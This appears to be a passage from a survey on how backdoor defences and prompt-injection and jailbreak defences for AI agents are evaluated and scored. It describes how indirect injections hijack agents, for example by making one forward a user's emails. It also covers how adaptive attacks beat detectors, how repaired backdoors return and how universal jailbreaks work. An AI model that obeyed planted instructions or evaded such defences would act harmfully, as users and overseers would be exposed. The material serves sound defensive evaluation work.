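The difference between the two falls ranges from −1 to 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a score from 0 to 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a defence scores less than 0.5 if it lowers accuracy by more than it lowers attack success.

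A score of 0.5 means that a defence did almost nothing, not that it was half effective. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports an average of 0.568 on CIFAR-10 for Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the network to ignore it. Neural Cleanse scores exactly 0.500 against five of the seven attacks, 0.519 against another and 0.959 against the last, so it worked well against only one attack.

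### What equal weights allow

Suppose one defence cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. Another cuts attack success from 100% to 0% but lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Their ratings are

- (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.965
- (1.00 − 0.82 + 1) / 2 = 0.59

The second defence destroys the classifier but still scores better than leaving the backdoor in place. Any defence that cuts attack success from 100% to zero on this network scores at least 0.54, because accuracy can fall by at most 92 points.

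Equal weights are appropriate if half of all inputs carry the trigger and all errors are equally harmful. By the break-even formula γ / (γ + A), the first defence is worthwhile once about 2% of inputs carry the trigger, but the second is worthwhile only once about 45% do. The 45% figure is generous to the second defence because it counts every label other than the target as a success. If only correct labels count, the threshold rises to 89%, because the network ruined by that defence would label only about 10% of triggered pictures correctly.

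The combined score δ, where lower is better, also ranks the ruined network (0.82) ahead of the infected one (0.92). Under the trigger, the infected network gets nothing right and the ruined one gets 10% right. But δ at least shows that both are very poor, whereas 0.59 looks like a modest improvement.

This happens in practice. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested their own defence alongside existing ones, including ANP, which prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Against the WaNet attack on a ResNet-50, ANP lowered attack success from 98.9% to zero, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.8% to 12.4%. The paper reports a DER of 60.5%, although the formula gives 59.2% from the accuracies in the same table.

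In another test in the same paper, CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, reduced a ResNet-18 infected with WaNet to 10.2% accuracy. Attack success stayed at 100%, and the rating was 8.4%. Both networks are useless, but their ratings differ by about 50 points, probably because the broken ResNet-18 gives almost every picture the target label, while the ResNet-50 tends to assign other labels.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences, partly fixes this. Alongside DER, it reports a robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in the share of triggered pictures that the network labels correctly. If that share rises from zero to 10%, the ruined classifier in the example above scores (0.10 − 0.82 + 1) / 2 = 0.14, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. The new score still weights the two changes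 equally, but it no longer counts a wrong label as a recovery.

Starting accuracy also affects the rating. On Tiny ImageNet, where networks start out less accurate, CLP almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 62.0% to 35.1%. The network lost 43% of its correct answers, yet its DER is 86.4% because DER counts only the 27-point difference. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) instead divides the accuracy after the repair by the accuracy before it, to allow for differences in starting accuracy between datasets.

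### Nine defences in two orders

Charging for lost accuracy can still improve on attack success alone. Iwahana and colleagues compared nine defences against six attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50. The infected networks had an average clean accuracy of 92.2% and an average attack success rate of 99.5%. These are the averages after each defence:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | DER | Place on attack success | Place on DER |
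|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 89.4% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 1 | 1 |
| SAU | 88.2% | 2.6% | 96.5% | 2 | 2 |
| FT-SAM | 90.3% | 6.5% | 95.6% | 3 | 3 |
| CLP | 50.4% | 9.8% | 74.0% | 4 | 7 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.4% | 13.6% | 92.6% | 5 | 4 |
| FST | 91.6% | 21.5% | 88.7% | 6 | 5 |
| ANP | 33.8% | 25.0% | 58.7% | 7 | 9 |
| TSBD | 81.3% | 27.5% | 80.6% | 8 | 6 |
| RNP | 57.6% | 41.0% | 62.6% | 9 | 8 |

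CLP has a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the network. But CLP loses 41.8 points of clean accuracy and fine-pruning loses only 0.8, so few users would prefer CLP, and DER ranks it three places lower. If we multiply each defence's average clean accuracy by the average share of triggered pictures that are not classified as the target label, roughly as δ would, we get the same ranking as DER.

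The paper's printed formula has the two changes swapped and a bracket misplaced, but most of the ratings in the paper's tables match the original definition.

On a ResNet-18, SAU, another fine-tuning method, has the lowest average attack success at 1.1% but comes third on DER. FT-SAM has an attack success of 2.0% but comes first on DER because its clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher than SAU's. Here, the choice between them does depend on how accuracy and security are weighted. If triggered pictures are common, SAU is the better choice for an owner who thinks a successful trigger would do several times as much harm as an ordinary error. If they are rare, the harm has to be much greater to justify SAU's lower accuracy.

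### Why researchers use it

Zhu and colleagues wanted a measure that accounts for both accuracy and attack success. Wu and colleagues adopted it because they thought it measured defence performance "more comprehensively" than the separate rates, which they also report. Keenan and colleagues use it as a "comparable single number summary", which helps when a table covers 25 combinations of dataset and attack.

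Their study also compares two kinds of defence. Some repair the network, while others, including their own, leave it unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. To make the two comparable, they count a rejected clean picture as an error and a rejected triggered picture as a failed attack. Among their methods that judge inputs one at a time, the best averages 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

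However, a detector needs a rejection threshold, and Keenan and colleagues choose the one that gives the highest DER. This keeps a detector's DER at 0.5 or above, because a threshold that rejects nothing leaves both rates unchanged. Two earlier detectors, STRIP and TeCo, score exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Defences that alter the network can score lower, and one of them, ABL, scores 0.124 against another attack. STRIP, the best earlier defence overall, has the same advantage, so the headline comparison is fair in this respect.

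Choosing the threshold this way also makes the equal weights part of the defence. The detector will reject an extra 4% of clean pictures to catch an extra 5% of triggered ones, which is a bad tradeoff if triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues say a user could instead set the threshold to reject a fixed share of trusted clean inputs, such as 5%.

### What clipping hides

The two maxima in the formula replace negative changes with zero, so a defence gets no credit for raising clean accuracy and no penalty for making the trigger more effective. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that such increases are rare. But in their CIFAR-10 results, FT-SAM raises clean accuracy against four of the ten attacks, and four of the nine defences raise it on average.

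The clipping can even change which defence wins. In the test against CLA, an attack that leaves the training labels correct, the infected network had a clean accuracy of only 84.55%. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% for normal training of the same architecture. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, first without clipping and then with 93.65% as the starting accuracy:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Published DER | Without clipping | From 93.65% |
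|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 82.55% | 0.18% | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| FT-SAM | 90.72% | 3.52% | 0.982 | 1.013 | 0.967 |

FT-SAM is 8 points more accurate than ANP on clean pictures and only 3 points worse on attack success, but it scores lower on DER because the formula clips its 6-point accuracy gain to zero. Without the clipping, FT-SAM ranks above ANP, as expected, although the score can then exceed 1.

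### The infected network as a reference

Removing a backdoor can raise a network's accuracy, and *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traces many of these gains to incomplete training. Networks usually finish training with a period of smaller adjustments, when the learning rate falls. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction for epoch 100 but also stops training then, so the reduction never takes effect. The attacks' designers had used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. Fine-tuning one of these infected networks improves its accuracy partly by finishing the training.

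To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each infected network with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a working backdoor. They then ran the same defence on the twin. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the WaNet twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, although there was no backdoor to remove. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.78 points. BadNets normally has a working schedule, and giving it WaNet's original, faulty one changed a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Each figure is an average over eleven training runs.

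When Xu and colleagues calculated DER from BackdoorBench's public results, clipping hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 cases with incompletely trained networks and in none of 25 cases with healthy ones. They also read 48 papers proposing backdoor defences and found two whose claims of removing backdoors without losing accuracy depended on the incompletely trained networks. One reported that its defence, CGD, improved accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. In a new test with the released code, CGD also raised the twin's accuracy, by two thirds as much as the infected network's.

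Xu and colleagues argue that a healthier reference leaves the order of defences within one attack unchanged, because all the defences start from the same infected network. When they recalculated DER with such a reference, none of the 28 pairs among their eight defences changed order. In the CLA example above, however, FT-SAM overtakes ANP once the reference accuracy exceeds about 85.9%, only 1.3 points above the infected network's.

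For an owner who already has an infected network, its present accuracy is still the right baseline, and an improvement from fine-tuning is real whatever its cause. The uninfected twin is a more useful baseline for a researcher who wants to know how much accuracy the defence itself removes, and it also helps an owner who only suspects a backdoor. Against BadNets, SAU lowers the infected network's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. If one suspect network in ten is infected, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39, or about 2.6 points, nearly twice the 1.39 that a benchmark would report. Abad and colleagues had already recommended testing defences on networks without a backdoor.

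### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes how an attacker can reactivate a backdoor from what remains of it after a repair. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), researchers retrained repaired models on small numbers of poisoned examples. Attack success became high again after as few as 50 examples in models repaired by fine-pruning or CLP, but rose much more slowly in models repaired by the researchers' own method, OrthoPurify. DER uses attack success measured immediately after the repair, so it doesn't reflect this difference unless the evaluator calculates it again after retraining.

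## Defences for language models and agents

A language model reads text and writes a response, such as an answer or a summary. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, which it uses in several steps to carry out a task. The model receives the user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

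Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In indirect injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or product review, and the agent may follow it when it reads that material. For example, an agent asked to summarise a person's inbox might also forward the messages to a stranger. In direct injection, the attacker's text is in the user's prompt.

Most quantities used for image classifiers have counterparts for language models and agents. The baseline is the same model or agent without the added defence. The share of tasks it completes when not under attack replaces clean accuracy. If a defence blocks suspicious requests, its drawback is the rise in wrongful refusals, where the system turns down harmless requests. The attack success rate is usually the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

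### The same product under another name

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced a combined score called Net Resilient Performance:

NRP = PNA × (1 − ASR)

PNA is the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. For a defended agent this has the same form as p_d × D, so subtracting it from the vanilla agent's PNA gives δ.

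The benchmark covers ten settings, including finance and e-commerce, with simulated tools. A task counts as completed if the agent calls every tool it needs, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. Zhang and colleagues used NRP to compare 13 language models from 2024, seven of which are shown here:

| Model | PNA | ASR | NRP | Place on ASR | Place on NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
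| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 11 | 1 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.5% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 64.4% | 28.1% | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 67.6% | 16.2% | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 9.8% | 31.1% | 6.7% | 3 | 7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 1.5% | 20.3% | 1.2% | 2 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1 | 13 |

The four models with the highest attack success rates also have the four best NRP scores. An agent that can barely use its tools is hard to hijack because it also fails at the attacker's task. Mixtral would be the best choice by attack success rate alone, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks.

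Zhang and colleagues did not calculate NRP for defences, but they published the figures needed to do so. The last column below is the product of the two rates for each model, averaged over the 13 models. Delimiters are markers placed around the user's request. The "instructional" defence adds an instruction for the agent to ignore all other commands, and the "sandwich" defence repeats the task after each tool's output. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt, and rewriting also adapts it to the intended task.

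| Attack | Defence | PNA | ASR | Fall in ASR | Mean NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | None | 29.5% | 28.0% | | 16.2% |
| Indirect | Delimiters | 22.5% | 25.0% | 3.0 | 11.5% |
| Indirect | Instructional | 26.6% | 26.3% | 1.7 | 14.8% |
| Indirect | Sandwich | 28.3% | 28.0% | −0.1 | 15.5% |
| Direct | None | 29.5% | 78.4% | | 5.0% |
| Direct | Rewriting | 26.4% | 44.5% | 33.9 | 12.1% |
| Direct | Paraphrasing | 27.7% | 56.9% | 21.5 | 9.6% |
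| Direct | Instructional | 26.6% | 76.8% | 1.6 | 6.1% |
| Direct | Delimiters | 22.5% | 79.1% | −0.7 | 5.4% |

Against indirect injection, ranking the three defences by NRP exactly reverses their ranking by reduction in attack success, and using no defence gives a higher NRP than any of them. The attack success rates are so close that the NRP ranking depends on task completion.

Even the small benefit of delimiters is doubtful. Nearly all of the 3-point average fall in attack success comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it dropped from 59.0% to 23.8%. Without that model, the average fall is 0.3 points. Delimiters also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's task completion from 8% to under 1%, so they may have protected the agent mainly by stopping it from working.

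On average, the best three defences against direct injection rank in the same order on both measures because the differences in attack success are much larger. The measures can still disagree on individual models. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting lowers attack success by 34.5 points and the instructional defence by 33.5, but the agent completes 29.7% of ordinary tasks with rewriting and 42.5% with the instructional defence. The instructional defence therefore has the higher NRP, at 16.0% compared with 11.5% for rewriting.

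NRP does not exactly match p_d × D, because D covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while Zhang and colleagues count every attacked task, including those the agent would have failed anyway. NRP also leaves out any damage done by an attack that misses its goal. Directly measuring how many tasks the agent completes under attack avoids both problems.

### Three measures in AgentDojo

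Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, made that measurement. Their benchmark has 97 user tasks involving office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. Pairing these with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. A program checks the state of the simulated accounts afterwards, since a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection. The researchers report:

- benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack
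- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects
- targeted attack success, the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results of AgentDojo's built-in defences on 76 of the tasks, using the published logs of a GPT-4o agent. The products in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

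| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 69.7% | 6.5% | 65.2% |
| Injection detector | 42.1% | 7.9% | 38.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.9% | 25.4% | 61.8% |

The tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted material. An agent asked to summarise emails then has no tool for sending them. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this fails when the agent cannot plan its tools in advance, or when the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of their cases.

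The detector stops the agent when a tool's output looks like an injection. It is close to the tool filter on attack success but scores far lower on the product because it raises so many false alarms. With the detector, the agent completes only 42.1% of tasks when nobody attacks, fewer than the 51.0% the undefended agent completes under attack. Judged by completed tasks alone, the detector would probably not be worth using at any attack share, so the case for it depends on a hijacked agent doing more harm than an unfinished task.

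The product can overestimate or underestimate utility under attack. For the tool filter it predicts 65.2%, but the measured figure is 56.1%, presumably because an injection can derail the agent without achieving the attacker's goal. In *CT0* (2026), the product is too low for an unguarded agent. The agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 cases, which gives a product of 54%. But the agent completed 42 of the 64 attacked tasks, or 66%. One possible reason is that an agent can carry out both the user's task and the attacker's. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's measures are not mutually exclusive.

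The same experiment compared three guards. One reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 but also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13. Another left 2 successful attacks and 22 completed ordinary tasks, so a guard can stop most attacks without a large loss of utility. The third, a fixed text filter, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks. The experiment used two fixed attacks per task, so these guards might do worse against an attacker who adapts.

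An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it fails to act. In tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act.

A defence can add less security to a stronger model. *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive version of the benchmark, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a detector called PIGuard. The original attack succeeded in under 10% of cases without a defence and in none with PIGuard, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard thus prevents fewer than 10 hijackings per 100 attacked tasks and leaves about 35 more tasks in every 100 unfinished. If attackers reach one task in 100, a hijacking has to do at least 350 times as much harm as an unfinished task for PIGuard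 to be worth using.

Attacks adapted to PIGuard succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking. Both rates are higher than the original attack achieved against the undefended agent. This does not show that PIGuard is worse than no defence, because a fair comparison would put equal effort into adapting the attack to the undefended agent.

### Utility and effectiveness judged separately

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that researchers should test effectiveness and general usefulness separately, each on a wide range of tasks. They object to the common practice of measuring usefulness by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judging model prefers one system's answer to another's. Similar win rates for the defended and undefended models against a third model don't show that the defence preserves usefulness,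 because both could beat a weak opponent and both could be poor, yet researchers have often drawn that conclusion.

Jia and colleagues therefore also measure absolute utility by comparing answers with known correct ones. They retested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. Earlier tests had relied mainly on a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a benchmark of seven language tasks:

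| Model | Absolute utility | Attack with fixed wording | Optimised, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The last two columns are average scores on the attacker's task, so lower is better. StruQ beats SecAlign on both utility and security against the attack with fixed wording, so any sensible score would rank it higher. StruQ offers no protection against the adapted attack, while SecAlign stops about half of the attempts. The researchers ran the optimised attacks on only 50 cases, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

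The two measures of utility also rank the defences differently. SecAlign appears to preserve more quality in direct comparisons with the undefended model, with a win rate of 36.4% against StruQ's 21.6%, but StruQ scores higher on absolute utility. Any combined score would depend on which measure it used.

Jia and colleagues had no undefended version of GPT-4o-mini to compare against, because OpenAI had trained the model with a defence called Instruction Hierarchy, which gives the developer's instructions priority over text from tools. They found an absolute utility of 0.71 and an attack score of 0.68 on the same benchmark. The attack score is high enough to conclude that the model is not secure. They also say that the model maintains its utility, but their own definition requires a comparison with an undefended model. Without that comparison, readers also cannot tell from these figures how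 much the defence helped.

For detectors, they report the share of clean texts flagged and the share of injections missed. PromptGuard missed no injections on this benchmark but flagged 89% of clean texts. Its AUC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones, was still 0.92. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC on a second benchmark yet missed 69% of injections, because AUC does not depend on the detector's threshold. Attacks adapted to Attention Tracker raised its miss rate from zero to between 66% and 96% on the first benchmark, depending on how much of the injected text the attacker could optimise, and to 100% on the second.

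Separate reporting remains common. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, reports utility and attack success as two numbers for eight defences.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that makes a model give harmful information it would normally refuse to provide. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that uses separate models to check the inputs and outputs of Claude, the company's language model. Anthropic trained these models on artificial examples generated from written rules about which content to allow.

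Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computing cost by 23.7%.

All three results are differences from the unguarded model, which suits a developer that already runs the model and is deciding whether to add a safeguard. Claude blocked 14% of the jailbreaks by itself, so crediting the classifiers with all 95.6% would overstate their gain, which is 81.6 points. The developer also needs to know the increases in refusals and computing, since the unguarded model already refuses some requests and uses some computing.

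If a successful jailbreak were no worse than a wrongful refusal, the classifiers would be worth using once roughly 0.5% of conversations were jailbreak attempts. This estimate assumes that the unguarded model rarely refuses ordinary requests, and it ignores the computing they require. If a jailbreak were a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, about five attempts per million conversations would be enough. The thousandfold ratio is more suitable for a safeguard against help with chemical or biological weapons.

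*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the old system, which judged Claude's answers without seeing the prompts, so attackers could ask for answers in disguised language. The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and answer together. A two-stage version uses less compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude computes while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

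| System | Added computing, relative to old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system is best on computing and vulnerabilities but refuses 140 more queries per million than the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably accept the extra refusals in return for an eightfold cut in computing.

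Multiplying the share of traffic not refused by the share of attempts without a vulnerability would hide this choice. The vulnerability rates are so small that the product ranks the four systems by how rarely they refuse, with the two-stage version first and production third. A tenfold increase in vulnerabilities would barely change the product, which also doesn't include computing.

The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the table's 0.073% for the old system, the drop is about 32%. Cunningham and colleagues had rebuilt the old system and set new thresholds, so the 87% probably reflects more than the new design. The same summary puts the added computation at roughly 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23.7%.

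The ranking on vulnerabilities is less certain than it looks in the table. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system and 13 in 695,000 on the old one. If the two systems were equally secure and the attempts were independent, chance alone would favour the production system by this much about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

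A developer can choose to refuse more requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of its cybersecurity classifiers for this reason in Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, so they block more requests that are probably harmless. Someone comparing only refusal rates would count this change as a step backwards.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

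A summary can be partly right, unlike an image classifier's label. Jia and colleagues score summaries by their overlap with a reference text, so a utility of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the summaries were correct. Multiplying this utility by the rate of failed attacks no longer gives the share of inputs the system handled properly.

Attack success is also a matter of degree. Cunningham and colleagues measure it against an unguarded model, counting an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as the unguarded model's answer. To count as high-risk, a vulnerability must produce such answers on more than five of eight questions. Disguising a request can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks.

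Image researchers limit what an attacker may do by capping the change to each pixel, but text attacks have no agreed equivalent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attack's success depended heavily on the injection's wording and its position in a tool's output, and they suggest limits on length or format as a future addition. The user's task also matters. In AutoDojo's banking tests, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left most to the agent and 13.9% where the instructions were complete. A gain over the undefended model measured on one mixture of tasks and attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the gain on another.

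Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be almost certain, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others, which the single-attempt average does not show.

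Later models do much better. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, and in a separate test by the security company Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, which matters if an attacker can show the same injection to thousands of agents.

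The most worrying jailbreak is a universal one, a single method that works on most or all harmful questions in an area. In Anthropic's public test of the original classifiers, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attempting jailbreaks, and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak. That is a negligible share of more than 300,000 conversations, but anyone who learned the method could reuse it. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production version of the successor. Experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort, but its low vulnerability rate does not indicate that they exist.

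Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks grades each jailbreak separately instead of averaging them. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Each of the five levels is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so a single jailbreak at the top level can outweigh many minor ones.
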